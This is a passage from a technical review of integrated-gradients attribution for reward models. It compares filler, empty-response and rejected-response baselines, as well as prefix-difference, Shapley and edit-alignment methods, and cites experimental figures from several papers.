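Enguehard compared padding and mask as fillers, using ordinary IG with 50 steps on three encoder models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of movie reviews. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the prediction falls when the 20% of tokens that the method ranks highest are hidden. A larger fall suggests that the method found tokens that matter. Switching from padding to mask raised comprehensiveness by between 0.11 and 0.35 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For RoBERTa on SST2,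 a set of single sentences from reviews, it rose from 0.227 to 0.405. Enguehard's own method, which moves one token at a time, depended much less on the filler.

The log-odds results are harder to interpret. Multiplying the input by its gradient requires no baseline, so this method's scores should not depend on whether padding or mask embeddings are used. But for BERT on SST2, its log-odds score is −0.454 in the padding results and −0.263 in the mask results, probably because the scoring procedure changed along with the baseline. Its comprehensiveness score is 0.092 in both, so the comprehensiveness gains look more reliable.

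Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also favor the mask token, for a nearly opposite reason. They suggest that the padding embedding may have changed during pretraining or fine-tuning, whereas Enguehard's objection is that it has not been trained. Either could be true of a given model. Their evidence is the output for texts that consist only of filler, from a model they do not name:

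| Filler | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They prefer mask because its output is nearer to zero. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, that criterion has no meaning, but the table is still a useful warning. The padding output falls by half between 1 and 50 tokens and then rises again, although none of these texts contains anything. If a reward model behaves like this, the attributions for a short and a long response start from different levels, and their totals are not comparable. A reviewer can produce the same table for a reward model with a handful of forward passes. (Where the response and its filler share a preference for length, that preference cancels and the attributions hide it.)

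Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues found the opposite of Enguehard's result in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025). They tested BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They compared all four fillers under full IG with 300 steps, kept the special tokens fixed, and used about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets. Mask did worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measures how well the top-ranked tokens reproduce the prediction on their own. Zero, padding and average were practically tied. The gaps were small, but they describe mask's disadvantage as statistically significant.

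Mask also had the smallest completeness gap for a given number of steps. The gap for zero was slightly larger, and the gaps for padding and average were the largest. The model's output for mask stayed nearly constant as texts got longer, which agrees with Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures for 25 tokens and up. The outputs for padding and average peaked on short texts and levelled off at a high value on long ones. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero embedding, partly because the model's output for it was usually closest to 0, but that reason again does not apply to reward models.

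Enguehard and Aghababaei and colleagues both used a RoBERTa-type model, so the architecture alone can't explain why their results disagree. Their tasks differ, and so does their scoring, since Aghababaei and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute value of the attribution. Neither study isolates the cause. It seems safest to conclude that the best baseline embedding can change from one fine-tuned model to the next, even when the models are closely related. Most reward models have no mask token, so the advice to use mask doesn't apply to them. For models without one, such as GPT-2, Enguehard recommends padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either zero or padding, but neither study tested its recommendation on such a model.

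### Autoregressive models have no trained blank

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of the usual filler embeddings is a suitable baseline for autoregressive models. These models are trained to predict the next token and see only real tokens, so they never learn what an empty position means. They have not learned to interpret zero or padding embeddings either, so their output for these is extrapolation. The paper proposes using a different kind of language model, Steerling-8B, which is trained to restore masked tokens. Its mask embedding therefore has a learned meaning of "no information at this position", and the paper uses it as the IG baseline.

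The point about autoregressive models seems correct, with the partial exception of padding tokens that also mark document boundaries. Those occur in pretraining, but one at a time, not a hundred in a row after a user's question. The claim about mask-trained models goes a little too far. Madsen and colleagues describe the IG path as running through states on which the model was trained. Training includes texts with some tokens masked, but not embeddings partway between the mask and a word, which make up almost all of a straight path.

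The Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models depends only on the scores of responses in the preference pairs, which don't include a response made entirely of fillers. Two reward models could therefore fit the same data equally well but give that response very different scores, say 0.9 and −2.0. Unlike the arbitrary constant for each prompt, this difference doesn't cancel when the baseline's score is subtracted. If both models give the real response 2.4, the attributions sum to 1.5 in one and 4.4 in the other. A reward model built on Steerling-8B would have the same problem unless its developers added masked responses to the preference data and decided how to rank them.

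### A comparison of fillers on process reward models

Of the filler comparisons described here, only the one by Wu and colleagues involves reward models. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), defines the influence of token $i$ as the change in the process reward model's score for a step when a null token replaces it and everything else stays in place:

$$\mathcal{I}_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

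Computing this exactly takes a forward pass for every token, so P2T uses the single-gradient estimate instead:

$$\mathcal{I}_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing).$$

The null embedding $e_\varnothing$ has the role of the filler. Within each step $s$, P2T turns the influences into weights and uses them to adjust the step's reward $R_s$ for each token:

$$R_i=R_s+\eta\,w_i R_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\mathcal{I}_i|}{\sum_{j\in s}|\mathcal{I}_j|},$$

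with $\eta=0.5$ by default. Suppose a step has a reward of 0.8 and three tokens with influences of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the token rewards 1.04, 0.88 and 0.88. The token that lowered the score gets the same reward as the one that raised it by the same amount. If the step had a reward of −0.8, the rewards would be −1.04, −0.88 and −0.88, so the heaviest penalty would fall on the token that did most to raise the score.

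P2T uses these token rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the solution's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes its tokens more or less likely. P2T then adds the token reward $R_i$ to the advantage of each token.

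For the filler comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, with ReasonFlux-PRM-7B as the process reward model. They report average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, from eight sampled answers per problem:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Plus the step's reward, the same for all its tokens | 50.6 |
| Plus P2T with end-of-turn token | 50.3 |
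| Plus P2T with zero embedding | 51.4 |
| Plus P2T with vocabulary mean | 52.5 |
| Plus P2T with padding token | 53.8 |

Results thus vary by 3.5 points depending on the null token, and the worst choice did slightly worse than no redistribution. Wu and colleagues attribute the ranking to how neutral each choice is. The end-of-turn token marks a response as complete, which bears on what the process reward model judges. The zero and vocabulary-mean embeddings carry no such signal, but they never appeared in the model's training. The padding token did appear in training, and it almost never occurs inside a solution.

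The explanation about the end-of-turn token is plausible, and it is a good reason not to use that token as a filler in IG either. The ranking of the other three is harder to apply to IG, because the single-gradient estimate evaluates the model only at the real input, never at the null token. Changing the null token from zero to padding only subtracts $\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}e_{\text{pad}}$ from each token's influence. IG, by contrast, computes gradients at blends of filler and response all along the path, so a model's odd behavior near an unfamiliar embedding directly affects its result, and the P2T comparison provides little evidence about that effect.

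It is also somewhat unclear which method produced the figures. The conference version of the paper reports the same four null-token results but gives a different formula, which passes the signed influences through a softmax instead of taking their absolute values. It also presents 52.6 and 53.8 as a comparison of the plain gradient with integrated gradients, while the later version presents them as a comparison of signed and absolute attributions. The 53.8 for padding may therefore come from a single gradient or from IG with a few steps, and the comparison of signed and absolute attributions is less certain than the later version suggests.

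Even with that settled, the results would be indirect evidence about attributions, because they measure how well another model does after training. A filler can yield useful training weights without identifying the tokens the reward model relied on. The redistribution is also small for most tokens. In a step of 200 tokens, the average adjustment is 0.25% of the step's reward, so any benefit must come from the few tokens with large weights. The table gives one figure for each null token and no measure of variation between training runs, so gaps of 1.1 or 1.3 points could be noise. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, more than with any change of null token, when Wu and colleagues replaced ReasonFlux with the weakest of the three text process reward models they tried.

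None of these studies compares fillers under full IG on a reward model trained on preference pairs. Padding is a reasonable first choice for a decoder-style reward model, unless the padding token also ends responses. Because the evidence for it is thin, a reviewer should repeat the calculation with at least one other filler, such as the vocabulary mean. The totals will differ, so comparing signs and rankings is more informative. If a flattering opening phrase ranks near the top with both fillers, that is worth reporting. A change in a token's sign may reflect only the choice of filler.

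## Using an empty response as the baseline

When the baseline is an empty response, the attributions sum to the reward score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. This total is easy to understand because it is the amount the response adds to the score. In the earlier example, the full response scored 2.4 and the empty response scored −1.1, so the attributions summed to 3.5 points.

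Ordinary IG can't use an empty response as its baseline because it needs a starting point for every embedding in the full text. A filler baseline provides these by having as many positions as the response, whereas an empty response has no positions. With the earlier 30 prompt and template tokens, 100 response tokens and one end-of-turn marker, the full text has 131 embeddings and the text with an empty response has 31. No straight line can join the two because they are points in spaces of different dimension. Two ways around this are to keep every position and make the response gradually visible, or to add the response tokens one at a time.

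### Fading the response in through the attention mask

Positions in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so a position that no other position attends to might as well be absent. An ordinary attention mask makes each position either visible or hidden, but nothing in the mathematics rules out values in between. Let $s_{tj}$ be the usual attention score of position $t$ for position $j$, and give each position a visibility $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The attention weight becomes

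$$a_{tj}=\frac{m_j\,e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{l\le t}m_l\,e^{s_{tl}}} .$$

The prompt and the end-of-turn marker keep $m=1$ throughout, while all response positions move together from 0 to 1. The embeddings never change. The attribution of token $j$ is

$$A_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial R}{\partial m_j}\,d\alpha,\qquad m_j=\alpha \text{ for every response token.}$$

By the same chain-rule argument as before, the $A_j$ sum to the score with the response visible minus the score with it hidden.

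Fading in the response through the attention mask has practical complications. Library code often treats mask values as on-off switches, so a reviewer should add $\log m_j$ to the attention scores, where $m_j$ is the mask value for token $j$, instead of passing in a mask of 0.5s. The logarithm is infinite at zero, but midpoint steps (0.05, 0.15 and so on) avoid that value. A hidden response also keeps its token positions, so the end-of-turn marker stays at position 131 instead of position 31, where it would be after a truly empty response. Llama-type models take distance into account when computing attention, so the two versions of "empty" can get different scores, and it is worth computing both.

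The shift in attention is also uneven. If all attention scores are equal, the response receives 24% of the marker's attention at $\alpha=0.1$, 62% at 0.5 and 76% at 1. Half the shift happens in the first fifth of the path, so this part needs more steps than the rest.

### Adding one token at a time

The other approach does without gradients. Let $V_t$ be the score of the prompt followed by the first $t$ tokens of the response, so that $V_0$ is the empty score and $V_T$ the full score. Give each token the change that it brings:

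$$A_t=V_t-V_{t-1}.$$

Adding these up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t=(V_1-V_0)+(V_2-V_1)+\dots+(V_T-V_{T-1})=V_T-V_0 .$$

Completeness is exact apart from rounding, so there is no gap to monitor. But the intermediate scores cancel whatever their values, so a correct total isn't evidence that they are meaningful.

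The credit each token receives also depends on the order in which the tokens are added. Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach and ammonia, and the response is "This is not safe", with one token per word. The table gives invented scores for building this response from either end.

| Left to right | Score | Change | Right to left | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −1.1 | | (empty) | −1.1 | |
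| This | −0.9 | +0.2 | safe | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| This is | −0.7 | +0.2 | not safe | 1.9 | +4.5 |
| This is not | 0.3 | +1.0 | is not safe | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| This is not safe | 2.4 | +2.1 | This is not safe | 2.4 | +0.4 |

Both columns of changes sum to 3.5. When words are added left to right, "safe" gets the most credit, 2.1 points, because it completes a correct warning. When they are added right to left, "safe" lowers the score by 1.5 points, because on its own it is dangerous advice, and "not" gets 4.5 points for reversing it. Left to right is the natural order for showing how the score developed as the language model wrote. It is no better justified than other orders for showing which words the score depends on, and it tends to give more credit to words that finish a thought than to words that set it up.

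### RED: prefix differences as training rewards

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these left-to-right differences to train language models. In ordinary training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward model's score is given only at the last token. RED applies the scalar head at every position in a single forward pass and rewards each token with the change in score from the previous position. These rewards sum to the full score minus the prompt-only score. Subtracting the prompt-only score doesn't change which policy is optimal, because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

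On Nectar, a dataset of questions with ranked answers, RED raised the average test reward of a LLaMA-7B model from 1.46 to 3.48. Its answers beat those of the model before reinforcement learning in 59.5% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO. The gains were smaller elsewhere. With LLaMA3-8B, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%.

These results don't establish that the differences are good attributions, because training also worked when the rewards were noisy. In the same paper, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward, with the same standard deviation as the rewards themselves, and adjusted the last token's reward to preserve the total. Training with these noisy rewards still beat ordinary PPO.

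In a more direct check, 20 people judged whether the token rewards looked reasonable for the most important words, and they approved 97% of the examples. They could answer only "reasonable" or "not reasonable" and had no other set of rewards for comparison. The questionnaire also measured whether the rewards matched human expectations, and even perfect attributions would fail that test if the reward model had an odd bias.

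Another weakness is applying the head mid-response, where its rankings can be close to chance. Nikulkov also found that the score often jumps sharply at the end-of-sequence token. RED assigns that jump to the token as its reward, although the token has no content. A reviewer can avoid this by adding the end-of-turn marker to every prefix before scoring it, so the head always reads a position it was trained on. For a 200-token response, this takes 201 forward passes instead of one.

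### SHAP and LIME: many subsets instead of one order

If no order is better justified than the others, a natural remedy is to average over orders. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this with SHAP in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, and also try a related method, LIME. Both methods hide various subsets of the tokens, score each version, and fit a linear model with one coefficient per token. They weight the subsets differently. SHAP's weights make each token's coefficient equal its Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding the token, taken over all possible orders.

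In the paper's toy example, "I like apples" scores 2.1, and the Shapley values of its three words, computed from all eight subsets, are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. Adding the words from left to right changes the score by almost the same amounts, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, because the words hardly interact. The order matters much more for "This is not safe", where "not" reverses the meaning of "safe".

The number of subsets grows from 16 for four tokens to about $10^{60}$ for 200, so Koo and colleagues use Owen values, which switch groups of tokens on and off together. The number of scores needed then grows only with the square of the length. They replace absent tokens with a mask token, so their "empty" response is a filler of the same length as the original, and their attributions have the weaknesses of that baseline.

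For training, they pass the token scores through a softmax, multiply the result by the reward, and mix it with the original reward. They choose the mixing weights over 25 trials of Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning settings when only a few trials are practical. The table shows average test reward and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model to the one before reinforcement learning.

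| Training reward | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF wins (%) | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token only | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned weights | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |

SHAP alone raised the win rate on one dataset and lowered it on the other. The combination did better on both, but some of that improvement came from tuning. The softmax also makes every token's share positive, so a word that lowered the score still receives part of a positive reward. The language model therefore learned from rewards that differed noticeably from the attributions SHAP and LIME produced.

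*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the signs of the attributions. It computes Shapley values for tokens, phrases or sentences, replaces removed units with blank spaces, and gives each unit its Shapley value as a reward. On Reddit summaries, the average reward rose from 1.60 to 4.35, while spreading the final reward evenly over all tokens gave only 1.68. More frequent rewards alone therefore don't explain the gain, so this is somewhat better evidence for the attributions than RED's results.

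However, SCAR sets the score of the empty response to zero by definition. The empty score enters each unit's Shapley value once, with weight $-1/N$ for $N$ units. Using 0 where the model's score is −1.1 lowers every attribution in a four-token response by 0.275, which is enough to turn a small positive one negative. Adding 10 to all the model's reward scores would raise each attribution by 2.5, even though the model would fit any preference data equally well. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, but the signs don't mean much. A reviewer should measure the empty score and subtract it from the other scores.

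### Is the empty score neutral?

Setting the empty score to zero makes more sense for a grader with a fixed scale. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), an early use of IG on models that output a single grade, explained two neural essay scorers. It used an "empty" input as the baseline because the grading rubric gives an empty essay 0. One of the models, SkipFlow, gave almost no credit to anything after the first 30% of an essay, and on average about 31% of the words reproduced its score to within a point.

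Even there, the network may not give the baseline a score of 0. The baseline was again filler, this time a row of zeros, and a rubric doesn't guarantee what a network outputs for that. Two of the eight essay questions had scales starting at 1 and 2, so a score of 0 is outside the range of their training data.

A reward model trained on preference pairs has no rubric, so it scores an empty response as an answer, and that score should depend on the prompt. If the user wants a recipe, an empty response is a failure, and almost any recipe will have a large positive total attribution. If the user wants help with a crime, an empty response is close to a refusal, and a compliant answer may have a negative total. Both totals are informative, but they measure the response against another answer rather than against an absence of signal.

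In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested nearly empty answers by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Mean scores ranged from −30.4 for one Skywork model to 16.6 for a model from another developer. A later version of that Skywork model, with the same base model, averaged −9.3. Near-empty answers therefore have no common score across models, at zero or anywhere else. Because each model's scores include their own arbitrary constant, the differences in means don't show that one model penalizes short answers more than another.

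Score differences within a model are more informative, because the constant cancels. A 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2 gave "LOVE" 4.6 and several words for violence about −9.5. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave "freedom" 3.4 and a fragment of programming code −11.4. Changing one token can therefore change the score by 14 points or more. In a left-to-right calculation, the first token's attribution is the score of that token alone minus the score of the empty response, so it could easily exceed the attributions of all later tokens.

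Some of that first step may have little to do with quality. For each of three versions of the question, at least seven of the ten models scored more common words higher, so an opening "The" might get credit partly for being common. This may not apply to most prompts, though, because the question asked for one word, and a single token is usually an incomplete response.

### Why unfinished prefixes are a problem

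Preference pairs rarely contain unfinished prefixes or all-filler responses, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of either. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimize this loss while giving partial responses any scores. In the paper's extreme case, every partial response scores 0 and only the complete one gets its real score. Prefix differences would then give all the credit to the last token. Another model could give every complete response the same score as this one but spread the credit evenly across the tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models that compute scores from token probabilities, where training on whole responses barely determines how the total is divided among the tokens.

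The theorem is about what the loss permits, but real networks generalize from finished responses to partial ones, and their partial scores do contain information. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final scores from a DeBERTa reward model on 50 prompts and found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. These figures may overstate how informative partial scores are. Partial and final scores share the prompt's constant $C(x)$, so if the correlation runs across prompts, the constant alone would produce some of it. Differences between prefix scores cancel the constant and depend only on what remains. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) finds that the score gap between two competing responses is smaller for shorter prefixes, which suggests that early tokens will tend to get little of the margin.

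Experiments that use partial scores to steer text generation support the same conclusion. Rashid and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one that they trained further on prefixes, labelling each prefix by whether its full response had won. On Reddit summaries, steering with the ordinary model gave an average reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for unsteered sampling. Steering with the prefix-trained model, using the same greedy decoding, gave 2.06. An ordinary model's partial scores are therefore informative, but training on prefixes can improve them.

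Training on prefixes also requires deciding what a prefix's score should mean. In Rashid and colleagues' version, it reflects the chance that the prefix becomes a winning response. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives a prefix the score of its best possible completion. Under that definition, a token gets a negative attribution only when it rules out the best completion still available, and otherwise gets zero.

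For an existing reward model, an easier precaution is to cut the response only at sentence boundaries and close each prefix with the end-of-turn marker. Preference data might contain short answers like "Exercise improves sleep." but not fragments like "Exercise improves". A five-sentence response then needs six scores, including one for the empty response. The result is coarser than a token heatmap and still depends on the order of the sentences, but with only five sentences, a reviewer can also score all 32 subsets and compute exact Shapley values.

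## Using the rejected response as the baseline

When the path starts from the rejected response, the attributions add up to the margin:

$$\sum_i A_i = R(E_c)-R(E_r)=r_c-r_r .$$

Here $E_c$ and $E_r$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the margin between their rewards, and the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ cancels from that margin. Both ends of the path are finished responses of the kind the reward model learned to compare, unlike a row of padding tokens. Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of every attribution, because the straight path then runs through the same points in the opposite direction.

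Using the rejected response as the baseline goes against the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to start from an input with no signal. A rejected response is full of signal, but that is appropriate when the question is why one response scored higher than another. But IG compares embeddings position by position, so each attribution belongs to a pair of tokens, one from each response, and depends on how the two texts line up.

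### A word in both responses gets zero

Suppose a user asks about mixing bleach and ammonia. The chosen response is "never safe" and the rejected one is "always safe". Give each word a single number: −1 for "never", 1 for "always" and 1 for "safe". Let the reward score be

$$R(u,v)=-2uv,$$

where $u$ is the first word and $v$ the second. The chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one −2, so the margin is 4.

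Along the path, $u$ moves from 1 to −1 while $v$ stays at 1. The gradient for the first word is $-2v=-2$ throughout, so its attribution is $(-1-1)\times(-2)=4$. The second word does not change, so its attribution is zero whatever its gradient.

Yet "safe" has opposite effects in the two responses. Its gradient, $-2u$, is 2 in the chosen response and −2 in the rejected one. If $v$ were 0 in both, both would score 0 and there would be no margin to explain. The zero attribution for "safe" still correctly reflects what differs between the texts, since only the first word does. But it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the reward model ignores "safe".

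A token can also get zero attribution by accident. If two independently written answers both have "the" as their 40th token, that token gets zero even if the sentences around it have nothing in common.

### One extra word shifts everything after it

Now suppose the chosen response is "Do not ever mix bleach and ammonia" and the rejected response is "Do not mix bleach and ammonia". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reward model gives each word the same score in any context and adds up the scores. Each chosen word's attribution is then its score minus the score of the word in the same position in the rejected response. The rejected response is one word shorter, so it ends with a filler that scores 0.

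| Position | Chosen | Rejected | Attribution by position | Attribution with the gap at "ever" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do (0.1) | Do (0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | not (0.9) | not (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ever (0.2) | mix (−0.7) | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| 4 | mix (−0.7) | bleach (0.3) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | bleach (0.3) | and (0.0) | +0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | and (0.0) | ammonia (0.4) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 7 | ammonia (0.4) | filler (0.0) | +0.4 | 0 |

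Without alignment, the absolute values add up to 3.0, which is 15 times the correct margin of 0.2, and most of that total falls on words that did not change. A completeness check can't reveal this problem because both columns sum to 0.2.

The filler has to go before the end-of-turn marker, so that the two markers stay opposite each other.

### Aligning by edit distance

A remedy is to align the two texts before running IG. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and computing it also yields an alignment. *Beyond Imitation* (2023) uses this alignment for training, comparing a poor response with its revision and giving different weights to added, deleted and substituted tokens. For IG, each matched or substituted token is paired with its counterpart in the other text, and each inserted or deleted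 token is paired with a filler.

These fillers change the texts at both ends of the path if each response has words that the other lacks. The attributions then sum to the difference between the scores of the texts with fillers. In the running example, the chosen response scores 2.4 and the rejected one 1.6, a difference of 0.8. If they score 2.3 and 1.2 with the fillers, the attributions sum to 1.1 instead. Two extra forward passes are enough to measure the discrepancy.

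Madsen and colleagues' objection to fillers in autoregressive models applies here too, although a few fillers among real words should disturb a model less than a hundred in a row. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared realistic edits with erasing or masking tokens. The erased and masked texts were unlike the usual input for instruction-tuned models, while models fine-tuned for the task were less sensitive to these changes. Reward models are fine-tuned, often from instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear which result applies to them. Hiding the gaps through the attention mask avoids filler embeddings but still leaves the surrounding words farther apart than in the real response.

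Alignments are also not unique. If the chosen response contains "very very good" and the rejected one contains "very good", either "very" could be the inserted token, and whichever one the alignment algorithm selects receives all the attribution.

Edit distance works poorly on responses written independently, because it counts tokens and ignores meaning. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), GPT-4o wrote three summaries of an article on hot dogs, two as haikus and one as a sentence. By Levenshtein distance, the first haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. Aligning two independently written responses mostly matches common words and punctuation, and pairs the rest more or less arbitrarily.

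It therefore makes sense to screen pairs before using this baseline. *DCRM* (2025) combines token-level edit distance, the margin and a difference in log-probability to judge how useful a pair is for training. Edit distance and margin are also informative here. IG can plausibly attribute a margin of 0.8 to particular edits when there are five of them, but probably not when there are 150.

The same problem arises in research on the internal circuits of language models. EAP-IG finds which internal connections matter by integrating gradients between a prompt and a corrupted version of it. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), aligned pairs can be built for templated tasks but are much harder to build for natural text.

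Another approach avoids aligning the texts. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied how a suggestion in the prompt changes a language model's predictions over a fixed response. They trained a small module to edit the hidden states in the middle of the model so that it would predict as if the prompt were different. They then ran IG from no edits to the full edits in 16 steps, so each position was compared with itself.

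Im and colleagues checked the attributions by removing one edit at a time. The attributions had a median rank correlation with the effect of removal of 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other. For the size of the edit alone, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.53. Each correlation covers only ten edits per text, including five picked for their large attributions. In the second model, the edits reproduced only 47.8% of the change in predictions, so IG can explain at most that part. The method would need a new training objective to work on reward scores.

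### Editing one response to make the other

A reviewer who can create new responses can avoid most token alignment problems by making a pair that differs in only a few words. *TLCR* (2024) has a language model revise the rejected response as little as possible, using the chosen response as a guide, and then finds the changed tokens with Levenshtein distance. It describes this as more straightforward than comparing the chosen and rejected responses directly. *VaPR* (2025), which builds preference pairs for vision-language models, found that targeted editing kept the two responses similar in wording and length even when they exceeded 100 tokens, while other methods produced larger differences at that length.

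The attributions then explain the margin between the rejected response and its revision rather than the original margin. If the rejected response scores 1.6 and its revision scores 2.2, the attributions sum to 0.6. The remaining 0.2 of the original 0.8 margin comes from differences that the revision did not reproduce.

Language models also tend to change more than they are asked to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects reward model scores. They added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant, or the reverse. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when its initial vowel was removed, and a naive comparison would attribute the 2-point difference to the vowel.

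Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time, back to the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel, had no typos and scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect was 0. This method works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Reber and colleagues also found that the effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller by this method than in a direct comparison of longer and shorter responses.

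For IG, this suggests using the two rewrites as the pair rather than the original and its rewrite. Unintended changes made during rewriting affect attributions less than they affect a single average, because a corrected typo has its own position and receives its own attribution, but this doesn't help with changes in tone or length, which have no position of their own.

### Two filler runs and their difference

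Alignment becomes unnecessary if each response starts from its own filler baseline and the reviewer subtracts the results. Let $f_c$ and $f_r$ be the scores of fillers as long as the chosen and the rejected response. The first run sums to $r_c-f_c$ and the second to $r_r-f_r$. Their difference is

$$(r_c-f_c)-(r_r-f_r)=(r_c-r_r)+(f_r-f_c).$$

The total is the margin plus a residual, $f_r-f_c$. In the earlier example, where the fillers scored 0.9 and 0.7, this residual was the missing 0.2. It is zero only if the two fillers score the same. Responses of equal length have the same filler, so the scores must match, but fillers of different lengths can score differently. With the padding outputs that Sinha Roy and Kundu measured, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 50 would leave a residual of −0.43. Their model was not a reward model, but a residual of that size would be more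 than half of a 0.8 margin.

The simplest remedy is to report the residual on a separate line, as a difference not attributed to any word. Another is to start both runs from the empty response and add one token at a time. Both runs then start from the same score, so the residual is exactly zero whatever the lengths of the responses. Fading the responses in through the attention mask may leave a small residual, because the end-of-turn marker stays at a different position in each text.

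Subtracting two runs also gives credit to shared words. In the "never safe" example, with zeros as the filler, each word gets 1 in the chosen response and −1 in the rejected one. After subtraction, each of the four words contributes 1 to the margin of 4, so the two occurrences of "safe" account for half of it. With the rejected response as the baseline, "safe" got no credit.

A disadvantage is that the two runs may have large totals that mostly cancel when subtracted. If each total is about 10 points with a completeness gap of 2%, the combined error could reach 0.4 points, half of a 0.8-point margin. Any oddities in the filler also affect the attributions.

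*GrAInS* puts the contrast in the score in a different way. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred output and a dispreferred one, it applies IG to

$$f(x)=\log P(y_{\text{pos}}\mid x)-\log P(y_{\text{neg}}\mid x),$$

with zero or mask embeddings as the baseline. The attributions go to the tokens of the prompt, while both outputs stay fixed. Removing the tokens with the most negative attributions made two language models favor the preferred output more, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect. That supports the signs of the attributions, but for prompt tokens in ordinary language models. The equivalent for a reward model is the method described earlier for questions about the prompt, where alignment is trivial because both texts have the same prompt. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) takes the same approach with image classifiers, applying IG to the difference between the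 logits of two classes.

### Counterfactual baselines in image models

Image researchers have used contrasting examples as baselines for longer, and alignment is easier with images. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another, and used the result as the IG baseline. To test the attributions, they copied the highest-ranked regions from the original image into the generated one and measured how much they had to copy before the classifier returned to the original class. Scores are higher when smaller regions are enough.

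| Dataset | Ordinary IG | IG with counterfactual baseline | Pixel difference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Fruit fly synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Counting triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Finding the missing shape | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The counterfactual baseline beat ordinary IG on all four datasets. But the method in the last column, which uses no gradients and only marks where the two images differ, did as well or better on three of them. Most of the benefit there came from having a good pair. The equivalent for text is to highlight the edited words, and a reviewer should check that IG adds something beyond that. The test favors the counterfactual baseline because it copies pixels between the same two images that produced the attributions. Eckstein and colleagues also dropped every image that their network failed to convert.

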